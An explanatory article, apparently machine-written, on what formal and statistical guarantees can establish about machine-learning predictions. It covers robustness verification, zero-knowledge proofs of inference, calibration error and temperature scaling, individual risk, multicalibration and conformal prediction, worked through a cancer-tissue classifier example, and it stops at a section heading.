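# Provability of machine-learning predictions: what formal and statistical guarantees can establish in regulated use

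## What would it mean to prove a prediction?

In machine learning, provability is the degree to which a mathematical argument can establish a claim about a model or one of its predictions. A model is a function that maps an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to a prediction. Because a computer fits this function to examples and nobody writes its rules by hand, an engineer cannot review them line by line as in a conventional program. Where a wrong prediction could lead to a refused mortgage or a death, regulators, auditors and customers want stronger evidence than a good test score, and some ask for proof.

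The demand for "provable" AI takes its wording from consulting. PwC's *2018 AI predictions* listed provability with explainability and transparency, and defined it as "mathematical certainty behind decisions". The firm expected end users and regulators to press for all three, which it said "exist on a scale". A year later, 61% of the 1,001 US executives surveyed for PwC's *Six AI priorities you can't afford to ignore* planned to build "transparent, explainable, provable AI models". The demand has lasted longer than the slogan. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* from ARIA, a British public research funder, describes business- and safety-critical domains that need quantitative assurances of safety. Levy and Perl (2026) note in *Bounding the Black Box* that the main AI rules and frameworks call for developers to show that high-risk systems are safe, but set neither a numerical threshold nor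 a method for showing it.

"Mathematical certainty" does not specify what one is certain of. A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, might take a microscope image of a patient's tissue and report cancer with a score of 0.97. *AI RMF 1.0*, the AI risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency concerns what happened in the system, including which data it was trained on, which version ran and who approved it. Explainability concerns how the system reached its decision. For the tissue image, an explanation might be a heat map of the pixels that raised the score. Interpretability concerns why the system decided as it did and what the output means to its user. Provability, by contrast, concerns whether a particular statement follows from particular premises.

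Explanation and proof do not always occur together in practice. NIST warns that a transparent system is not necessarily an accurate one, and a heat map can highlight the cells a pathologist would look at even when the classifier got the slide wrong. A program can also prove a property of a network by ruling out one case after another, without giving the pathologist anything she would recognise as a reason. PwC's "scale" needs some qualification too, because an argument either establishes its conclusion from its premises or it doesn't. Arguments can still differ in how much the conclusion covers and how much people must accept as premises, so a vendor can make a product look more provable by choosing an easier claim.

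### The model as a function

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a large set of examples that people have labeled with the right answers. The weights are then fixed, so the model is a mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input. This makes it possible to prove things about it. Retraining produces a different function, and a proof about the old one does not apply to the new one.

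*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a neural network as a graph of small operations, usually arranged in layers, that together compute a function. A typical unit multiplies each input by a weight learned in training, adds the results and a constant to get the weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and then applies a non-linear function to z. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), so negative sums become zero and positive sums stay the same. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. One of the smallest possible examples is f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which gives 7 for x = 3 and 0 for x = −2. A tissue classifier does the same kind of arithmetic with millions of weights on a long list of pixel intensities.

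The last layer of a classifier usually turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With two classes whose raw scores are a and b, this operation (softmax) gives the first class exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). If the raw score for cancer exceeds the raw score for "no cancer" by about 3.5, the output for cancer is 0.97. Softmax guarantees only that the outputs have the form of probabilities, so whether 97 in 100 patients with such a score have cancer, a property called calibration, has to be checked against patient data.

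### Specifications and guarantees

Proving something about a model requires a specification, which states precisely what outputs are allowed for which inputs. Albarghouthi writes a specification as a precondition, which defines a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which the outputs must satisfy. For example, let c be a greyscale image with pixel values on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A specification might require the classifier to give the same class as c to every image whose pixels are each within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel in c. This property is called local robustness, and *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that research on verifying learned models has largely concentrated on it. Even a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the precondition covers far more images than anyone could test one at a time.

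Other specifications come from knowledge of the task. One of Albarghouthi's examples is a network that steers an aircraft away from others by choosing the action with the lowest score. If another aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the network's own aircraft is flying fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. This rule is meant to keep the network from making unnecessary turns to avoid distant traffic.

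Rules of this sort rarely describe good behaviour fully. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), which deals with models that predict sideways ground movement in earthquakes, presents its specifications as necessary but not sufficient. A model could meet them all and still have learned something physically absurd that none of them covers. Software also cannot determine whether a specification is the right one. Lean, a widely used proof checker, checks a proof against the formal statement, but *AutoAssumption* (2026) notes that a person still has to confirm that the statement means what people in the field intend.

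Once there is a specification, a guarantee can take two forms. A deductive guarantee holds for every input in the stated set, with no probability attached. For example, the output of the earlier function f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) lies between 1 and 3 whenever x lies between 0 and 1. Over that range, 2x + 1 rises steadily from 1 to 3, and the ReLU doesn't change it because it is never negative. This proves the claim for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. If the set is widened to run from −1 to 1, the single counterexample x = −1, which gives 0, is enough to disprove the claim.

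A statistical guarantee holds with a stated probability, given assumptions about how the data were produced. Suppose a hospital runs the tissue classifier on 1,000 images with known diagnoses and it classifies 940 correctly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem, limits how likely a sample average is to be far from the true average. Here, the chance of a gap wider than five percentage points is at most 2·exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.05²), which is under 1.4%. The hospital can state with better than 98% confidence that the true accuracy lies between 89% and 99%. The theorem itself is proven, and the probability comes from the random draw of the 1,000 images. The theorem assumes that these are independent draws from the population that the accuracy figure describes. If the staff picked easy slides, or the laboratory changes its stain next month, the guarantee does not apply to the hospital's patients.

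Levy and Perl observe that formal methods need full access to the weights and run into severe computational limits as networks grow, while statistical methods can treat the model as a black box but are only as reliable as their sampling.

Marketing tends to conflate proof with measured accuracy. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS announces a tool that checks language models' answers against a company's rules. The same sentence contains the claims "up to 99% accuracy" in detecting correct responses and "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations". An accuracy rate does not apply to a valid deduction. Presumably the software deduces whether a formal statement complies with formal rules, and the 99% describes how often the whole process is correct, including the translation from ordinary prose into logic. A buyer would want separate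 information about what the software proves and how accurate the whole process is.

### Four claims about one image

Someone who asks for proof of the 0.97 might have any of these claims in mind:

- Origin: the model that the vendor declared really did produce this output from this image.
- Stability: the model would report cancer for every image similar to this one.
- Rate: outputs of this kind are right at a stated rate.
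- Diagnosis: this patient has cancer.

All of these claims depend on premises, which differ considerably from one claim to the next. The same dependence exists outside machine learning. *SWE-Proof* (2026) notes that even the proofs for a verified operating-system kernel or compiler hold only under explicitly stated assumptions.

The origin claim matters when the model runs on someone else's computers. A vendor could save money by quietly running a smaller model than the one it advertises, and the hospital would see only the score. If the vendor published the weights, the hospital could rerun the model and compare, as *zkComposer* (2026) points out. Vendors usually want to keep their weights secret, but a zero-knowledge proof can establish that a computation was done as declared without revealing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the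 steps. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the vendor to one set of weights. Its software then rewrites the network's arithmetic as a long list of algebraic constraints and generates a proof that the committed weights, the input and all the intermediate values satisfy them. The hospital's software checks the proof in milliseconds to seconds. Random challenges make a false proof overwhelmingly likely to fail the check, and the small chance that one passes has nothing to do with patients or data.

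Generating the proof is the slow part. *zkComposer* reports that one system took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token text that the language model had generated in 94.55 milliseconds, roughly 1,560 times as long. Proofs for image classifiers take less time. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives 88.3 seconds for an early proof of one prediction by the image network VGG-16, and 2.2 seconds with a later tool. *Beyond Training* (2026) still judged the overhead for the largest models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use, and found that none of four vendors offered such proofs. That judgement may be quickly becoming outdated, since the survey by Xia and colleagues lists a system called Attestable at 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor.

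The hospital has to assume that the cryptography is sound, that the algebraic version faithfully represents the model, and that the vendor committed to the right weights. Other methods need less computation but rest on different assumptions. Trusted hardware requires trusting the chip's maker, and repeating the computation at several providers works if at least one of them is honest. All of these methods verify that a prediction came from a particular model, whether or not that model is good.

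The premises for proving the stability claim are the weights, an exact description of the arithmetic, and a definition of "similar". Deduction from these premises is enough to settle the claim, and existing programs can do this for networks of limited size. The proof needs no assumptions about patients or data collection. However, its coverage depends heavily on the definition of "similar". A proof that covers every image within 0.1 of the original at each pixel does not cover the same slide turned by ten degrees or a second slice from the same biopsy. If the classifier is wrong about the original image, a proof of stability shows that it is also wrong about every image the definition counts as similar.

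The rate claim depends on facts about the world, so establishing it requires cases with known diagnoses, a reason to trust those diagnoses, and the assumption that the cases resemble future patients. It also requires deciding which outputs count as "of this kind", such as all positive reports, all reports with a score above 0.95, or only those from one hospital's scanner. The same patient can belong to all of these groups, and each group can have a different rate. Once these questions are settled, the result is a statistical guarantee about a group.

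The patient cares about the diagnosis claim, but no proof about the function alone can establish it. Two patients' slides could produce identical images even though only one patient has cancer, perhaps because a technician swapped two labels or because benign cells looked malignant. The model is a function, so it gives both patients 0.97. Any theorem about the model and the image is equally true for both patients, so it cannot imply that a particular one has cancer. A faster computer or a better prover would not help, because the missing information is not in the function.

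This limit does not apply to every program. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the factorial, which he could do because mathematics defines what a factorial is. Albarghouthi argues that nobody has such a definition for recognising a cat in a picture, which is the whole reason for using a learned model. The same is true of recognising a tumour on a slide.

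One can always deduce a prediction from a model's score by adding a premise. For example, if we assume that every image this classifier scores above 0.95 comes from a patient with cancer, the diagnosis follows from such a score in a single step. The deduction is valid, but the premise is a claim about patients, and one healthy person with a score of 0.96 would refute it.

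## What does a confidence score say about one case?

The tissue classifier's 0.97 comes from softmax, which works the same way for any number of classes. With K classes and raw scores z₁ to z_K, the output for class k is e to the power of its raw score, divided by the total of these powers over all the classes:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

For raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives outputs of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the raw scores would keep the classes in the same order but raise the top output to 0.87. The formula doesn't compare the scores with patients' actual diagnoses, so it gives no reason to prefer 0.67 to 0.87.

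Any link between these outputs and real frequencies has to come from training. Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of −log p over the examples, where p is the output for the right answer. The expected value of this loss is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). But a network learns from a finite set of examples. Once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can reduce the loss further by making its raw scores larger, even if that makes it overconfident on new images. In one of the paper's experiments, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% during part of training while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

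### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y is the true class and P̂ is the model's confidence, usually the largest softmax output. Of all predictions with confidence 0.8, for example, 80% should be right. No test set can check this for every p, because an exact score such as 0.9713 may occur only once. Analysts therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

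ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number, acc_m is the share of the bin's predictions that are right, and conf_m is their average confidence.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, state a probability for each, and then attempt them. After the team removed unclear and already settled entries, 87 remained, and the model solved nine of them. The confidence here is a number the model wrote in its answer, not a softmax output, but the calculation is the same, and the data set is small enough to do it by hand.

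| Stated confidence | Conjectures | Average confidence | Share solved | Gap | Gap × conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 20.0 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 10.8 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 9.3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 3.6 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.9 |

The last column adds up to 44.6, and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. The scores still had some use for ranking, since the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 0.75 or above and only 5 of the other 70. The ECE probably overstates the miscalibration for conjectures in general, because the model picked the ones it scored highest.

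A model's ECE changes with the choice of bins and, as *V-ECE* (2026) points out, does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. A low ECE also does not make a model useful. A model that gives every patient the overall cancer rate has an ECE of zero. So does one that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence, an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

The most common way to correct confidence scores is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same positive number T before softmax. Developers choose the T that gives the highest likelihood on labeled cases held back from training. A T above 1 makes the outputs more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. With T = 2, the gap of 3.5 between the tissue classifier's two raw scores shrinks to 1.75, and 0.97 becomes 0.85. The scores stay in the same order, so the predicted class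 doesn't change. However, two images with the same raw scores always get the same correction, so temperature scaling cannot fix a score of 0.97 that is too high for one hospital's patients and too low for another's.

### How well current models do

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was much more confident than accurate, while a small network of an older design was well calibrated. The claim that modern networks are overconfident no longer fits image models well, though many later papers repeated it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer networks tend to be underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. Temperature scaling helped only when new images resembled the ones used to choose the temperature.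 On the most heavily corrupted images, it raised the ECE of another network, EVA, by 0.034.

Tissue images show a similar pattern. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) trained simple classifiers on the outputs of eight image models, using six datasets and six amounts of training data. The classifiers were underconfident in 252 of the 288 combinations, and temperature scaling failed to reduce the ECE in 49. With 1% of the training labels, classifiers built on CLIP, a general-purpose model, were the worst of the eight at telling classes apart on three datasets, but after scaling they were the best calibrated on those three datasets. On one of them, the CLIP classifier put 92% of the test images in a single class.

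How developers turn a model's features into scores can matter more than the model. The pathology model CONCH can classify a tissue image by matching it to captions. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) found that CONCH was right 76% of the time this way, but its ECE was 0.61 because its confidence was so low. Its average confidence must have been around 0.15, barely above the 0.11 that an even split over nine tissue types would give. In *SCALE*, Liu and Hassanpour (2026) trained a small classifier on CONCH's features for a different set of images and got an ECE of 0.045.

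A language model's confidence can mean several things. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question many times and used the share of answers with the most common meaning as its confidence. By this measure, base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated. They attribute this to training, which tends to make easy changes that lower the training loss. If a base model were right only 60% of the time at 70% confidence, making those answers slightly less likely would be such a change. Reinforcement learning to follow instructions broke the calibration. Step-by-step reasoning did too, probably because the model cannot predict its final answer before working it out.

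Users of commercial models usually see only the confidence that the model states in words or numbers, and how well this matches the model's accuracy varies widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time gives 0.1875. The best models scored 0.103, but five did worse than guessing. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to its stated confidence. Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate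 into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.033 on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms, but every model tested had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.31 when judging whether future advances were feasible.

Flawed test data can distort all of these figures. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.032 for a network tested on new patients. The ECE fell to 0.003 when the data were split by image, so that scans of one patient could appear in both training and testing. A buyer who saw only the lower figure would think the model about ten times better calibrated than it was on new patients. Errors in an answer key can also make a model look worse calibrated than it is. Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, fell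 from 56 to 49 percentage points when *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected the exam.

### One patient, many groups

Even if the tissue classifier passes every calibration test, this patient's chance of cancer may not be 97%. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) introduces calibration as the question "how far can we trust each individual prediction?", but the check it describes needs many predictions. If a forecaster gives a 70–80% chance of rain on 50 days and it rains on 38 of them, the forecasts are about right as a group. The count does not show whether 75% was the right number for any one of those days.

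In the same way, a calibrated 0.97 means that 97% of the patients who get this score have cancer. The score can be right on average for these patients and still be wrong for recognisable groups of them. Liu and Hassanpour found signs of this in a set of bowel polyp images that seven pathologists had each labeled. A classifier built on the PLIP model had an ECE of 0.033 overall but 0.310 on the images where the pathologists were most divided. For a classifier built on UNI, the ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.150. There were only 164 of these difficult images, or about 11 per bin if they are spread evenly. With so few per bin, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. The UNI result is therefore weak evidence, but chance can hardly explain the PLIP result.

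Moreover, the group of patients who share a score depends on the model. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when there is some way of grouping cases such that each case's score equals the rate in its group. Any grouping will do. Imagine a population of 400 patients, with these numbers having cancer:

| | Irregular cell nuclei | Regular cell nuclei | All |
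|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| 60 or under | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| All | 140 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 180 of 400 |

One model uses only age and gives 0.60 to everyone over 60 and 0.30 to everyone else. Another uses only the nuclei and gives 0.70 if they are irregular and 0.20 if they are regular. Both are perfectly calibrated, but a 67-year-old with regular nuclei gets 0.60 from the age model and 0.20 from the nucleus model. Data from more patients would not resolve this difference, because each model's scores already match the rates for its groups in the whole population.

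A doctor would use both features, which gives this patient 0.30. This number uses more information, but it is still the rate in a group. Family history might divide those 100 patients into 50 with a rate of 0.50 and 50 with a rate of 0.10, and a genetic test might divide them again. If the process continues until the patient is alone in the group, the rate is just the patient's diagnosis, recorded as 0 or 1.

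A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates do not show which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It affects ordinary clinical practice, where valid methods using different risk factors can give the same patient very different risk estimates (Stern 2010, *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*).

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers the risk that a person called Sam will die within a year. As people are matched to Sam on more details, the death rate among them might settle at a limit, which would be Sam's "deep" risk. Dawid sees little reason to expect such a limit and little hope of finding evidence for it, since fewer people match Sam with each added detail.

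Dawid then takes the opposite approach, starting with a forecaster's probabilities for individuals and asking which group frequencies they must match. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall but not on the odd-numbered days alone. Dawid therefore requires calibration on every subset of cases that one could pick out using the forecaster's own information. If two forecasters use the same information and both meet this requirement, their probabilities must converge as cases accumulate. But changing the probabilities for any finite number of people doesn't affect whether a forecaster meets the requirement, so it never determines Sam's probability. No general method is guaranteed to produce such forecasts, either. Dawid says of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!", but concludes that forecasts which survive many tests deserve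 some limited confidence.

For decisions such as parole, Dawid suggests that a statute could list the characteristics that a risk assessment may use. This would settle which group counts for legal purposes, but the assessment would ignore other facts about the person.

### Making models agree

In 2018, Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group on a long list, including groups that overlap. Their algorithm searches for a listed group and score level where the average prediction differs from the observed rate by more than a set tolerance, then shifts those predictions to match. Each shift reduces the model's squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end.

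If the list contains both age groups and both kinds of nuclei, the age model fails, because among the patients it scores at 0.60, only 30% of those with regular nuclei have cancer. The nucleus model fails in the same way. Among models that use only these two features, the one that passes gives our patient 0.30. Multicalibration rules out many calibrated models that ignore relevant information. But someone has to choose the list, and if family history is not on it, the model can be badly wrong for patients with a family history of cancer. Very small groups also have too few cases to test.

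In 2021, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a standard for predicted probabilities called outcome indistinguishability. In a hospital, the real diagnoses would be replaced with simulated ones, generated by flipping a coin for each patient, weighted by the model's probability. The model passes if no test on an agreed list can distinguish the simulated records from the real ones. When the tests can also use the model's predictions, the requirement is closely related to multicalibration. One patient's probability then means that a model the agreed tests cannot refute assigns that number to the patient, and this meaning doesn't depend on diagnoses being random. However, another model might pass the same tests while giving that patient a different probability, and if the patient already has a tumour, its presence is no longer a matter of chance.

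*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Aaron Roth and co-authors, 2022) shows how disagreement between two models can be used to correct them. Nobody can measure an individual probability directly, because the event happens only once. But if two models differ substantially on many patients, and one gives the higher number to all of them, the actual rate among those patients cannot match both models' averages. An analyst can compare the averages with the data to find a model that is wrong there, then shift its predictions. In the example, the age and nucleus models give 0.60 and 0.20 to older patients with regular nuclei, whose actual rate is 30%. Lowering the age model's prediction to 0.30 brings the two within 0.1 of each other. Repeating such corrections makes both models more accurate and ends with close agreement on almost everyone, provided there are enough data from the disputed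 groups.

This removes the serious objection to using models for individual decisions that an equally good model would have given a very different answer. If two available models still disagree widely about many people, their developers have not made full use of the data. But agreement does not show that the shared number is this patient's true risk. Both models may give about 0.30 because neither uses family history. They may also still differ about the few people on whom the method allows disagreement.

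### What data cannot show about one person

Even if, contrary to Dawid's view, each patient does have a true risk given everything in the image, no amount of data is enough to find it without further assumptions. Barber (2020) shows this in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* The paper considers methods that use labeled cases to compute an interval that contains a new patient's true risk with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The methods must work for every possible distribution of images and diagnoses. If no exact image ever occurs twice, the average width of the interval has a minimum that does not shrink as the data grow. At the 90% level, the average width is at least 0.9 if every patient's true risk is 0.5, about 0.83 if it is 0.3, and 0.15 if it is 0.97.

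Two imaginary hospitals illustrate the reason. At the first, every patient has a risk of exactly 0.5. At the second, half the patients have a risk of 1 and half have a risk of 0, with no recognisable pattern in the images to separate them. At both, every image in the records is different and has a single diagnosis, and about half the diagnoses are positive, so no amount of such data can distinguish the hospitals. A valid interval at the second hospital must usually contain the patient's true risk, which is 0 or 1. Because the data look the same at both hospitals, the method's intervals must also extend that far at the first, where every risk is 0.5. The hospitals would soon be distinguishable if the same image could recur many times with a fresh diagnosis each time.

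We can get narrower intervals by assuming that similar images carry similar risks. This medical assumption is often reasonable, but we cannot fully test it with the data, and two images that otherwise look alike can carry different risks if only one shows a small cluster of abnormal cells.

The alternative is to estimate something less ambitious than an individual's risk. Gupta and colleagues consider the average outcome among patients with the same score, which is what calibration concerns. If scores can take any value in a range, exact scores hardly ever repeat, and the problem of the two hospitals returns. They prove that temperature scaling therefore cannot guarantee calibration for every distribution, however much data one uses to choose T. A guarantee is possible if the model gives only a limited number of different scores, because many patients then share each one. (Conformal prediction,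 which outputs a set of possible answers instead of a risk, also escapes the problem.)

Suppose a hospital sorts the classifier's scores into ten bins and randomly samples 1,200 patients with known diagnoses from each bin. By Hoeffding's inequality, it can state with 95% confidence that the true cancer rate in every bin is within five percentage points of the observed rate. If 1,152 of the 1,200 patients in the top bin had cancer, the hospital can replace the patient's 0.97 with 96%, give or take five points. That is the rate among all patients in the top bin. Using a hundred bins would describe narrower groups but require roughly ten times as many patients.

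## What does a conformal prediction set guarantee?

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of a probability. For an image of colon tissue, it might output "normal mucosa or cancer-associated stroma" where a classifier would report "normal mucosa, 0.55". The user picks a target such as 90%, and the method adjusts the size of the sets so that they contain the right answer at least that often on average. This guarantee, called marginal coverage, holds for any model, however inaccurate, and for any distribution of images and diagnoses. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their colleagues developed the method in the 1990s.

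### Building the set

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and some labeled cases that the model did not see in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe for classifiers. With nine tissue types, 99 labeled images and a target of 90%, it goes like this:

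1. Set the 99 images aside as calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the model does badly on it. A common choice is 1 minus the softmax output for the true tissue type. If the model gave the true type 0.97, the score is 0.03, and if it gave the true type 0.20, the score is 0.80.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90.
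4. For a new image, work out the score that each tissue type would have if it were the true one. The set consists of every type whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then includes every type with a softmax output of at least 0.15. An image with outputs of 0.55 for normal mucosa, 0.30 for stroma and very little for any other type gets a set of two types. An easy image, for which only one type reaches 0.15, gets a set of one. If the model spreads its output so evenly that no type reaches 0.15, the set is empty.

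The same method works for numerical predictions. If a model predicts the width of a tumour, the score can be the size of its error in millimetres, and the set is the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

### Why the sets contain the truth

The proof assumes only that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. A random sample of 100 slides drawn without replacement from a hospital's archive is also exchangeable, although the draws are not independent, because no slide can be drawn twice.

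The new image also has a score for its true tissue type, still unknown, which brings the total to 100 scores. Because the model was fixed beforehand, the same rule produced every score, so the scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 100th. The set contains the true type exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens when it ranks between 1st and 90th among the 100. The probability of that is 90/100, and ties can only raise it.

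In general, the coverage is k/(n + 1) when there are no ties, which is never below the target and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). The "+ 1" matters when there are few cases. With ten cases and a 90% target, the rule gives 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the threshold is the largest score and the coverage is 10/11, or 91%. Without the "+ 1", the threshold would be the ninth smallest score and the coverage would be only 9/11, or 82%. With eight cases, k is 9 but there are only eight scores, so the set has to include every tissue type.

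This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but a bad model produces large sets. If the scores were pure noise, each type would enter the set 90% of the time whether or not it was right, and the average set would contain 8.1 of the nine types. Two conformal systems with the same target will both meet it, so they are better compared by the size of their sets.

Mishandling the data can invalidate the proof. If the calibration images come from the training data, the model will usually do better on them than on new images, and the threshold will be too low. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes an exercise on a less obvious mistake, which is to try two models on the calibration cases and keep the one with the smaller error. That model's advantage may be partly due to luck, which would not carry over to the new case.

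Holding cases back from training also reduces accuracy. Full conformal prediction avoids this by training on all the cases, including the new image. Because the new image's type is unknown, the software retrains the model once for each possible type, with the image labelled as that type, and checks whether the image looks unusual among the others. With nine types, the model must be trained nine times for every patient, which is rarely practical for a large network.

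### What the 90% refers to

The 95% probability in the conformal theorem applies to the whole procedure, before the calibration cases and the patient are drawn. That probability can change once the set is known, since an empty set, for example, has no chance of containing the patient's disease. Bellotti and Zhao describe a patient, John Smith, for whom a conformal predictor outputs diseases B and D at the 95% level. They interpret this as a 95% probability that he has one of the two, but the theorem does not support that interpretation.

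The difference matters if doctors treat some sets differently from others. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 200 get a set with all nine tissue types, which always includes the right one, and 800 get a single type, which is right for 700 of them. Coverage is 900 out of 1,000, exactly the 90% target. But if doctors act only on the single answers, they will be wrong 12.5% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for small and large sets, which would reveal this.

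### One calibration, many patients

A hospital would normally calibrate once and then use the same threshold for thousands of patients. Its coverage over those patients depends on which calibration cases it happened to draw, so it might be 86% or 94%, and it will stay there until someone recalibrates. The guaranteed 90% is an average over all the calibration samples the hospital could have drawn.

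We can work out how far a single calibration is likely to stray from the average, provided that the cases are independent draws from one population (exchangeability is not enough here) and the scores are continuous. Replace each score with the share of the population whose scores are lower. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model. The hospital's coverage is the share that belongs to its threshold, so it behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. As the derivation in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows, this follows a well-known distribution:

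coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

Its mean is k/(n + 1), which is the marginal guarantee again. Its lower tail gives the chance of a bad calibration, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out. For a target of 90%, the formula gives:

| Calibration cases | Threshold | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | largest score | 90.9% | 19.7% |
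| 50 | 46th smallest | 90.2% | 11.2% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 90.0% | 6.0% |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 90.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% | under 0.001% |

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on medical images. They used a public collection of patches from stained slides of colon tissue, each labeled with one of nine tissue types, two of which are associated with colorectal cancer. They trained a classifier on 10,000 patches and divided the rest into two parts. They made many separate calibration sets of 10 to 200 patches from one part and measured the coverage each one produced on the other part. Average coverage was above 90% at every size shown, as the theory requires, but with 10 patches, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%.

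That is almost exactly what the formula predicts. With ten cases the threshold is the largest score, so coverage falls below 85% only if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of the population. The chance of this is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. The formula also fits the result with 200 patches, where the shortfall had practically disappeared.

Kladny and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction's usual selling point, that it works with calibration sets of any size, can give hospitals a false sense of safety. They are right about the marginal guarantee. They also say that the guarantee for a single calibration is informative only when the calibration set is large, which seems a little harsh, since the formula was accurate with ten cases. A hospital with ten cases could have used it to learn in advance that it had a one-in-five chance of a poor result.

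The hospital can also guard against an unlucky calibration sample by using a higher threshold. With 99 cases, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th reduces the chance that coverage is below 90% to about 2.5%. This raises average coverage to 95%, so the prediction sets are larger. With fewer than 29 cases, even using the largest score as the threshold cannot give 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

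These numbers are counts of independent cases. Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so a hospital may learn little more about its next patient from 1,000 patches taken from ten patients than from ten patches. For the guarantee to apply to new patients, the exchangeable units must be patients.

### Errors other than a miss

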